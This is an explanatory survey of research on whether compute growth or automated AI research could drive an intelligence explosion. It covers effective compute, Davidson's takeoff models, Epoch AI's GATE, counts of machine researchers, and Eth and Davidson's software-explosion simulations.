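# Compute scaling and research automation as drivers and measures of an intelligence explosion

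## What an intelligence explosion is and where AI progress comes from

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems that are good at AI research would help build better systems, which would help build still better ones, and progress would speed up as this repeated. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen and, if it could, what would drive the acceleration. Some point to growth in the number of computer chips and of AI systems running on them, while others point to AI that makes research itself more productive, even without more chips.

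The definition comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, who acknowledge that making it precise is tricky and leave that to future work. Economists tend to want a more precise definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of an equation, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the infinity as a sign that the equation will stop fitting the world before that point.

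Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An explosion that runs on better software alone has to meet this condition. Meeting it is no guarantee of an explosion, though, because the acceleration could be slow or could soon run out. (A related phrase, "recursive self-improvement", is best handled with care. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found some people using it for any feedback from AI models to their own improvement and others only for growth that is fully autonomous.)

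### Good's argument

In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this among the early statements of that worry. According to the same timeline, the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1959. His 1965 article is the version most often cited.

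Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use. Good did predict that the first would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a sound guess now that the leading AI systems are neural networks.

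Ord points out that the argument implicitly requires the process to repeat. The first machine has to design a second, the second a third, and each has to be better at designing machines than the last. Even then, an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. Good ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or the loop may stall because it needs something that better designers cannot supply. Much of the modern debate concerns the first possibility and a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which measures whether growth in research labour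 outruns the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

The modern debate also drops Good's starting point, a machine that beats people at everything. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and Ord counts the loop as running even where people still do almost all of that work. Chip design has long had a similar loop, since engineers design new computer chips with tools that run on earlier ones. According to Chan and colleagues, AI could differ from earlier loops like this in how large a share of the work of producing the next generation it might take over.

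### What goes into AI progress

The most visible input is compute, meaning computing power, and AI companies use it in three ways. They use *training compute* to make a model, by running an enormous amount of data through a neural network and adjusting the network until it performs well. They use *experiment compute* to test research ideas, usually by training many smaller or partial models to see which changes help. They use *inference compute* to run a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do research inside the company.

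Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experimental work, including training that never fed directly into a public product. They found no public data on how much inference compute AI companies devote to research. This gap matters because inference compute determines how many AI systems a company could use as researchers.

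Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that number. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which nobody yet knows. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of human researchers, so the AI workforce would be far larger even if the estimate is much too high.

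Those researchers, human or AI, supply *research labour*, the work of deciding what to try, writing the code for it and interpreting the result. Labour and experiment compute depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers who lack compute cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and that extra compute is wasted unless there are ideas worth testing. Both have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. When both inputs grow together, it is hard to work out afterwards how much each contributed to progress.

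*Data* is what a model learns from. For years this was mostly internet text and demonstrations by human experts. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this limit by having the model attempt problems, checking its attempts with a program, and training it on the ones that succeed. AI research may suit this method fairly well, since an AI agent can make a change and quickly measure whether it helped. Biology may suit it less well because feedback can come from slow and expensive physical experiments.

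The remaining input, *algorithmic efficiency*, describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Other estimates in their survey range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of making a model. They warn that figures for the compute behind models since 2024 are uncertain.

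Unlike the other inputs, algorithmic efficiency comes from research. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, research labour and AI capabilities together produce better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce greater AI capabilities. Those capabilities then go back into research, as in Good's loop.

### Hardware and software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two ways to get more compute. A developer can spend more money on chips, or hardware researchers can design chips that do more for the same money. Either way, someone then has to manufacture the chips and build data centres to hold them, and Chan and colleagues describe those cycles as years long. An AI system that invented a much better chip would therefore have to wait for the chip to be manufactured before running on it.

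Software has no such delay. Software here means nearly everything in AI progress apart from the hardware: the structure of the network, the training method, the selection of data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and instructions that turns a model into an agent. A company with a better system can use it for research almost immediately, on machines it already owns. Much of the recent literature therefore concentrates on a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Holding the chips fixed isolates the effect of software. In practice companies would keep buying chips, and Forethought's report notes that this would make an explosion more likely than a software-only analysis implies.

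Software progress can let a new AI system use less compute to do what an old one did, but it can also let the system do new things or do the same things better. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful conversation and giving it a convenient interface, and nobody has a good way to express that gain as a reduction in compute. The distinction is not always clear, because a company that can train more efficiently may use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model.

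Good's argument was about intelligence, but many recent mathematical models track efficiency instead, largely because it is easier to quantify. In those models, doubling efficiency means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In Tadepalli's (2026) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, greater capability lets AI take over more research tasks, and greater efficiency raises its output on the tasks it has already taken over. In this model, a software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

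### Effective compute

A developer can get a better model from more compute or from better algorithms. *Effective compute* puts both on one scale by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains a model with four times as much compute as last year and methods that are three times as efficient, the model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute.

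If we treat those figures as illustrative yearly rates, training compute grows 4x a year, efficiency grows 3x, and effective compute therefore grows 12x. If AI assistance then doubles the speed of efficiency progress, two years of that progress happen in one. Efficiency grows 9x a year (3 × 3), and effective compute grows 36x (4 × 9) instead of 12x.

Going from 12x to 36x a year makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than three times. Growth of this sort compounds, so we compare speeds by how long a given multiplication takes. That time depends on the logarithm of the annual growth factor, and the logarithm of 36 is about 1.4 times the logarithm of 12. A tenfold gain in effective compute takes about eleven months at 12x a year and a little under eight at 36x. Efficiency progress is twice as fast, but overall progress speeds up less because training compute, which accounts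 for more than half of the growth at 12x, has not sped up.

To double the overall speed, effective compute would have to grow by 12 × 12, or 144x a year. If training compute still grew 4x a year, efficiency would have to grow 36x a year, about 3.3 times its old speed. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to improve at 2.3 times its old speed to keep overall progress at the same speed.

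| Illustrative case | Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Speed of efficiency progress | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4x | 3x | 12x | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency progress doubles in speed | 4x | 9x | 36x | 2 | 1.4 |
| Overall progress doubles in speed | 4x | 36x | 144x | 3.3 | 2 |
| Training compute frozen, overall speed unchanged | 1x | 12x | 12x | 2.3 | 1 |
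| Training compute frozen, overall speed doubled | 1x | 144x | 144x | 4.5 | 2 |

Labour is only one input to efficiency gains, so researchers who work twice as fast will not double the pace of efficiency progress unless their experiments keep up.

The multiplication is also a simplification, because it assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues' example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low. In one set of estimates in the survey by Cunningham and colleagues, pretraining efficiency improves 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. Some of the gains credited to better algorithms would therefore not have appeared without growth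 in compute.

### Driving an explosion and detecting one

What would drive an intelligence explosion is a separate question from how to detect one. The number of chips is a reasonable gauge of AI progress for a regulator as long as chips account for most of that progress. In a software-driven explosion, capabilities would rise sharply while the chip count barely changed, and Forethought warns that rules based on computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers. Effective compute would reflect the acceleration whatever its cause, but the total alone would not show which factor had sped up.

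Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the speed of AI progress from its cause in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration in two parts. First, overall capabilities progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to become that fast. Second, the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Progress could meet the first part but not the second, as the dispute over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the assessment's finding as development around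 twice as fast as a year earlier, while Tadepalli accepts that there was an acceleration but credits much of it to compute.

Chan and colleagues therefore ask companies for two sets of figures. Outsiders would need the first set to judge how likely a software-driven explosion is. It covers how much research is held back by compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs, and how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders would need the second set to notice that such an explosion had begun. It covers the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving. Even if a company published the whole second set, outsiders could still be unable to tell whether its progress would keep accelerating if deliveries of new chips stopped.

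## The case that growth in computing drives it

AI has improved as companies trained models with more compute, and a company can buy compute far more reliably than it can buy new ideas. More chips also let more AI systems work at once, and each generation of chips can run more of them than the last. The case for an intelligence explosion adds that these systems earn money that pays for more chips, or help design and manufacture them, so growth in computing leads to further growth.

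### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. If pretraining efficiency grows 2.5x a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then training compute accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth in effective compute (log 5 / log 12.5). The highest estimate in their survey is that efficiency grows 10x a year across the whole process of making a model, which would lower the share to about 40%. Both figures may understate the importance of compute, because some algorithmic gains only appear in large training runs.

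Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the observed 5x.

The usual unit for counting AI chips is the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts a chip as two H100-equivalents if its rated speed for low-precision operations is twice that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implied a similar total of 22.5 million, starting from 10 million and assuming growth of 2.25x a year. Epoch AI's estimate has a smaller starting stock and faster growth.

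Computing at the leading companies has grown faster than in the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

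These rates are very high, but 5x every year is a constant rate of growth. Growth in the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has slowed, from about 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024. For compute to drive an intelligence explosion, AI has to speed up the growth of compute.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (by economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. It extends Bio Anchors, an earlier framework that forecasts advanced AI from the compute needed to train it. The central assumption is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train the second kind of AI even with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount. The time is then the gap between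 the two kinds of AI in training compute, divided by the rate at which more compute and better algorithms close it.

The distance is how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000x, with a plausible range of 10x to 100 million x. Davidson acknowledges that the evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which would make it roughly 100,000x. Comparisons of human and animal brains suggest closer to 100x.

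The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying the quality of the software, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. A simple version of the calculation leaves out any help from AI. In this version, investors "wake up" to AI's value, and the largest run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. Effective compute grows about 5x a year until that share reaches a ceiling, and about 2.5x a year afterwards. At the average speed, a 10,000x increase takes about eight years. In a more careful version with extra bottlenecks, it takes about twelve.

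Davidson then models AI doing part of the research. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can put all their time into the other half and get twice as much of it done. AI does at least twice as much of its own half too, so total output at least doubles. If AI does far more than that, output rises further, but the human half increasingly limits it. Under Davidson's best guess about how strong this limit is, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. Output is therefore 2 to 8 times as high when half of the tasks are automated, and 4 to 64 times as high when three quarters are.

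The full model repeats this calculation in small time steps. More effective compute automates more tasks, which speeds up research on chips and software. It also raises economic output, which makes more money available for the next training run. This feedback cuts the twelve years to about five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median was about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a similar chance of more than a decade. In the median results, software quality and computation per dollar each double about every three years when full automation is a decade away, and every two to four months when it is one year away.

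Several of Davidson's growth assumptions now look too slow. Davidson expected worldwide spending on AI chips to double every three years after the wake-up. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, a rough counterpart, has grown about 70% a year, doubling about every 16 months. Davidson also expected chip performance per dollar to double about every three years at first, but it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If effective compute grows 12.5x a year (5x from compute and 2.5x from efficiency), it would cross a 10,000x gap in under four years, even without any acceleration from AI. But nobody has established that the gap is 10,000x, and growth may not continue at the current rate for that long.

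The model also leaves out training data, and its rule for investment is crude. Spending jumps to a new path when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, whether or not spending that much would be profitable. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky".

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces that rule with a decision about investment. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Some of the investment goes into chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software.

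The simulation has three parts. The first converts this investment into effective compute. The second uses the amounts of compute for training and running models to calculate how many kinds of work AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. The third combines the digital workers with people and capital to produce output, and the planner reinvests some of it in AI. Spending on chips grows because automation makes it worthwhile, but this growth has limits. Building quickly costs more than building gradually, energy can run short, and users can add a fixed resource, such as land, to the model.

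GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, and its results depend on the user's inputs, especially the amount of compute required for full automation. It is therefore better evidence that the loop is coherent than that it is strong. The basic version also assumes that the planner knows the future. Epoch AI expects that uncertainty about returns would reduce investment, and offers an optional setting to account for it. Real AI companies also face competition, which the planner does not, so they could invest more or less than the planner does.

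### Better chips and more factories

AI could also work on the chips directly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In the *chip technology* loop, AI takes over research at chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and suppliers of factory equipment such as ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, and produce more chips. Both loops are slower than the software loop.

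| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to upgrade factories and produce new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and their probabilities don't account for regulation or conflict. The chip technology figure is based on past progress, in which each doubling of hardware research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well as thinking, so extra AI labour alone would achieve less, but even far fewer than five doublings could exceed the one needed for acceleration.

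For chip production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build. If the robots also improve the design even slightly, each doubling of the workforce takes less time than the last. Scarce raw materials could undo this, though innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three loops are running.

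This is good support for the view that growth in computing could eventually drive an explosion, but much weaker support for the view that it will happen soon. The loop most likely to cause one has the longest delays, and it depends on robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. Even the chip technology loop has to wait for new chips to be made, and one estimate based on Nvidia's revenue is that making as many as already exist takes about a year. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so an explosion needs all three loops. It starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months. An earlier software explosion could shorten the delays, but then software would have started the acceleration.

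### Counting machine researchers

Analysts usually estimate how many researchers a stock of chips could support by dividing the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens that match a day of human work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI did this for GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. They also estimated about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message traffic, and their median estimate was 19 trillion.

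The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not do as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

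Chan and colleagues used the same method to reach their figure of 20 million. Their tenfold margin either way covers only uncertainty about the number of tokens in a researcher-day, not about how many tokens OpenAI can generate.

It also leaves out the possibility that expert-level AI would cost more to run than today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much computing, the 20 million would become 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers at frontier companies. If it needed 10,000 times as much, there would be only 2,000. But running costs fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped 13x a year since 2023. At that rate, a system 100 times too expensive would become affordable in under two years. However, the estimate describes performance that some model has already reached,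 so it does not show how expensive the first expert-level system would be.

These calculations include all the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models, but most of it serves paying users or ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI could reassign those chips to research, but it would lose income that pays for new chips. The choice may become harder because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

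The AI research workforce is growing much faster than the human one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define *AI research effort* as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution as all the AI systems at work. The compute for running models grows about 2.5x a year, and each unit of it runs about ten times as many systems of a given ability as it did a year earlier. If both trends continued until AI research effort matched human research effort, AI research effort would be growing 25x a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year.

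MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth about 600 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two growth rates (2,400% and 4%). Measured by doubling times, the difference is smaller but still very large, at about 80 times. AI research effort would double about every two and a half months, and human research effort about every 18 years.

Growth in computing accounts for about 70% of the growth in AI research effort if we credit hardware with the efficiency gains that come from more training compute. Without that credit, software contributes more, since the 25x growth combines 2.5x from more computing power to run models with 10x from efficiency. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, and on their figures training compute supplies more than half of the growth in effective training compute.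 The usual unit of compute may also understate how much chips are improving at this sort of work. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in one year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6x.

### Money, power and factories

The leading companies have been able to grow their compute faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Growth in Davidson's 2023 model slows for the same reason, falling from 5x to 2.5x a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the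 chips.

To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

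Supporters of the compute view can accept this, since it is what happens in GATE when the loop is strong. There are signs of the first stage. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considered almost certainly unsustainable. However, spending that customers shift to AI companies from other suppliers can pay for only so many chips, so the loop depends on AI increasing what the economy produces.

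It also takes time to turn money into chips and working data centres. One company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, so they can gain very little by outbidding other buyers. Further growth needs new production capacity. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

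Companies have avoided some of this by training for longer. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and on current trends the leading companies will reach that length around 2027. Power is a less immediate limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected in 2025 that the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000x before electricity and other limits stopped them, which would take less than six years at 5x a year.

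None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. If companies spent the same amount every year, they would keep adding chips, and each year's chips would be better than the last. But growth in the total stock of computing power would gradually slow towards 49% a year, the rate at which performance per dollar improves. An intelligence explosion driven by computing would require AI to lift these limits faster than the leading companies reach them.

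### What the extra researchers could do

Even with a correct count of machine researchers, we would not know how much research they could do. Running a million copies of a model may not help if the model cannot do the task at all. Denain, Ho and Sevilla warn against reading their 7 million as the number of jobs that AI could take over, because current systems cannot do some tasks however much computing they use. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

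Ability could matter more than numbers even when every copy is competent. Chan and colleagues suggest that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, because the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, a company could get more from its compute than the number of systems suggests by running fewer but smarter ones.

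Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers. Ten times as many might not speed it up by as much, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and some problems have to be solved in order. Machine researchers also compete with their own experiments for computing power, because a chip running a researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

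## The case that automated research drives it

Once AI does all the research, an improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many AI systems also doubles the workforce looking for the next improvement. One that makes each system smarter or faster has a similar effect. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument in a March 2025 Forethought report. If they are right, progress could keep accelerating without new chips.

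The workforce would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. The first systems able to do all the research might cost far more to run, but that cost would fall as software improved. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they roughly guessed that automation would shorten this to a month or two.

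Progress might then speed up further or slow down. Each improvement enlarges the workforce, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next one takes more work.

### A toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Every paper takes the same amount of work, and the researcher never gets smarter. Better software only lets the same hardware run more researchers. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers.

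Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers write six papers in three months, and four researchers write eighteen in four and a half. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle".

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four finish the third in a little over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so the times add up to a finite total: 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. In this model, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

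The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If each software doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last, *r* is 1/log₂ *k*.

| Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | *r* | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 | Slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Speeds up |

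Software could improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* were 3, they would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With *r* at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to a year of current progress from chips and software together. That improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

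Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4, but they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. That range includes both outcomes, so they conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes.

The returns must eventually fall to zero, since software cannot improve forever. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect this soon after full automation. Humans are probably the first species intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent possible. The first fully automated researchers will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. An explosion is therefore more likely if full automation comes early, before researchers have used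 up the best ideas.

Past gains may be a poor guide to *r*, however, because some algorithms work well only in large training runs, and those runs would stop growing if the stock of chips did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against an explosion but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and training runs do not grow much in that time. How often companies measure progress is a guess, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it.

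### How much progress in one year

The toy model shows how progress could accelerate, but not how far it would go. To estimate that, Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The simulation assumes that from then on, the stock of chips stays fixed, research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review.

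Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. If compute stopped growing, three years of AI progress would therefore require as much software progress as normally takes six years.

They multiply the time for each doubling of software by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) to get the time for the next. Here *p* measures how much extra labour helps when it all works in parallel on the same chips. The rule matches the toy model if *p* is 1, but their best guess is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress only about 23% faster. A low *p* weakens both acceleration and slowdown. They also lower *r* by a fixed amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.

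They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

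The estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five researchers. Their direct estimates of how much this workforce would speed up AI progress ranged from 2x to 20x, averaging 5x, or 10x for software alone. When they estimated separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure for software rose to 28x. A simple economic formula gives 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

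Their estimate of the distance to the limits is much more speculative. They assume that training the first such system takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000x improvement. They also guess how far AI could surpass the brain, since the brain learns from little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and has slow internal connections. They allow for a total improvement of between 10⁶x and 10¹⁶x. Effective compute has grown about 10x a year, so that range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the same rate. By comparison, the largest efficiency gain they cite for language models is about 100x, over three years.

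The simulation gives these probabilities:

| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure of the results seriously. They are more confident in the broad finding that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

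The one-year figures follow almost entirely from the guess about the initial speed-up. If the speed of software progress jumped once and then stayed constant, three years of AI progress in one would require a jump of more than 6x, and ten years in one would require more than 20x. Under the range that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up, the chances of jumps that large are about 60% and 17%, very close to the results of the full simulation. The feedback loop matters more over four months. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in that time would be about 21% instead of 41%, and ten years would be impossible.

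At the median values, the feedback is weak. The second doubling takes 97% as long as the first, and *r* drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the limits. The results also depend on the assumption that software accounts for half of past progress. If its share were a little over a third, as estimates for pretraining suggest, fitting three years of AI progress into one would require a jump of about 8x, and the chance of this at a steady speed would fall from 60% to just under 50%.

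### How much weight the guesses can bear

One early reader of the paper objected that its length and formal presentation made the forecast look far more solid than its inputs. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300, or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. People who saw only the headline probabilities would probably overestimate the evidence behind them.

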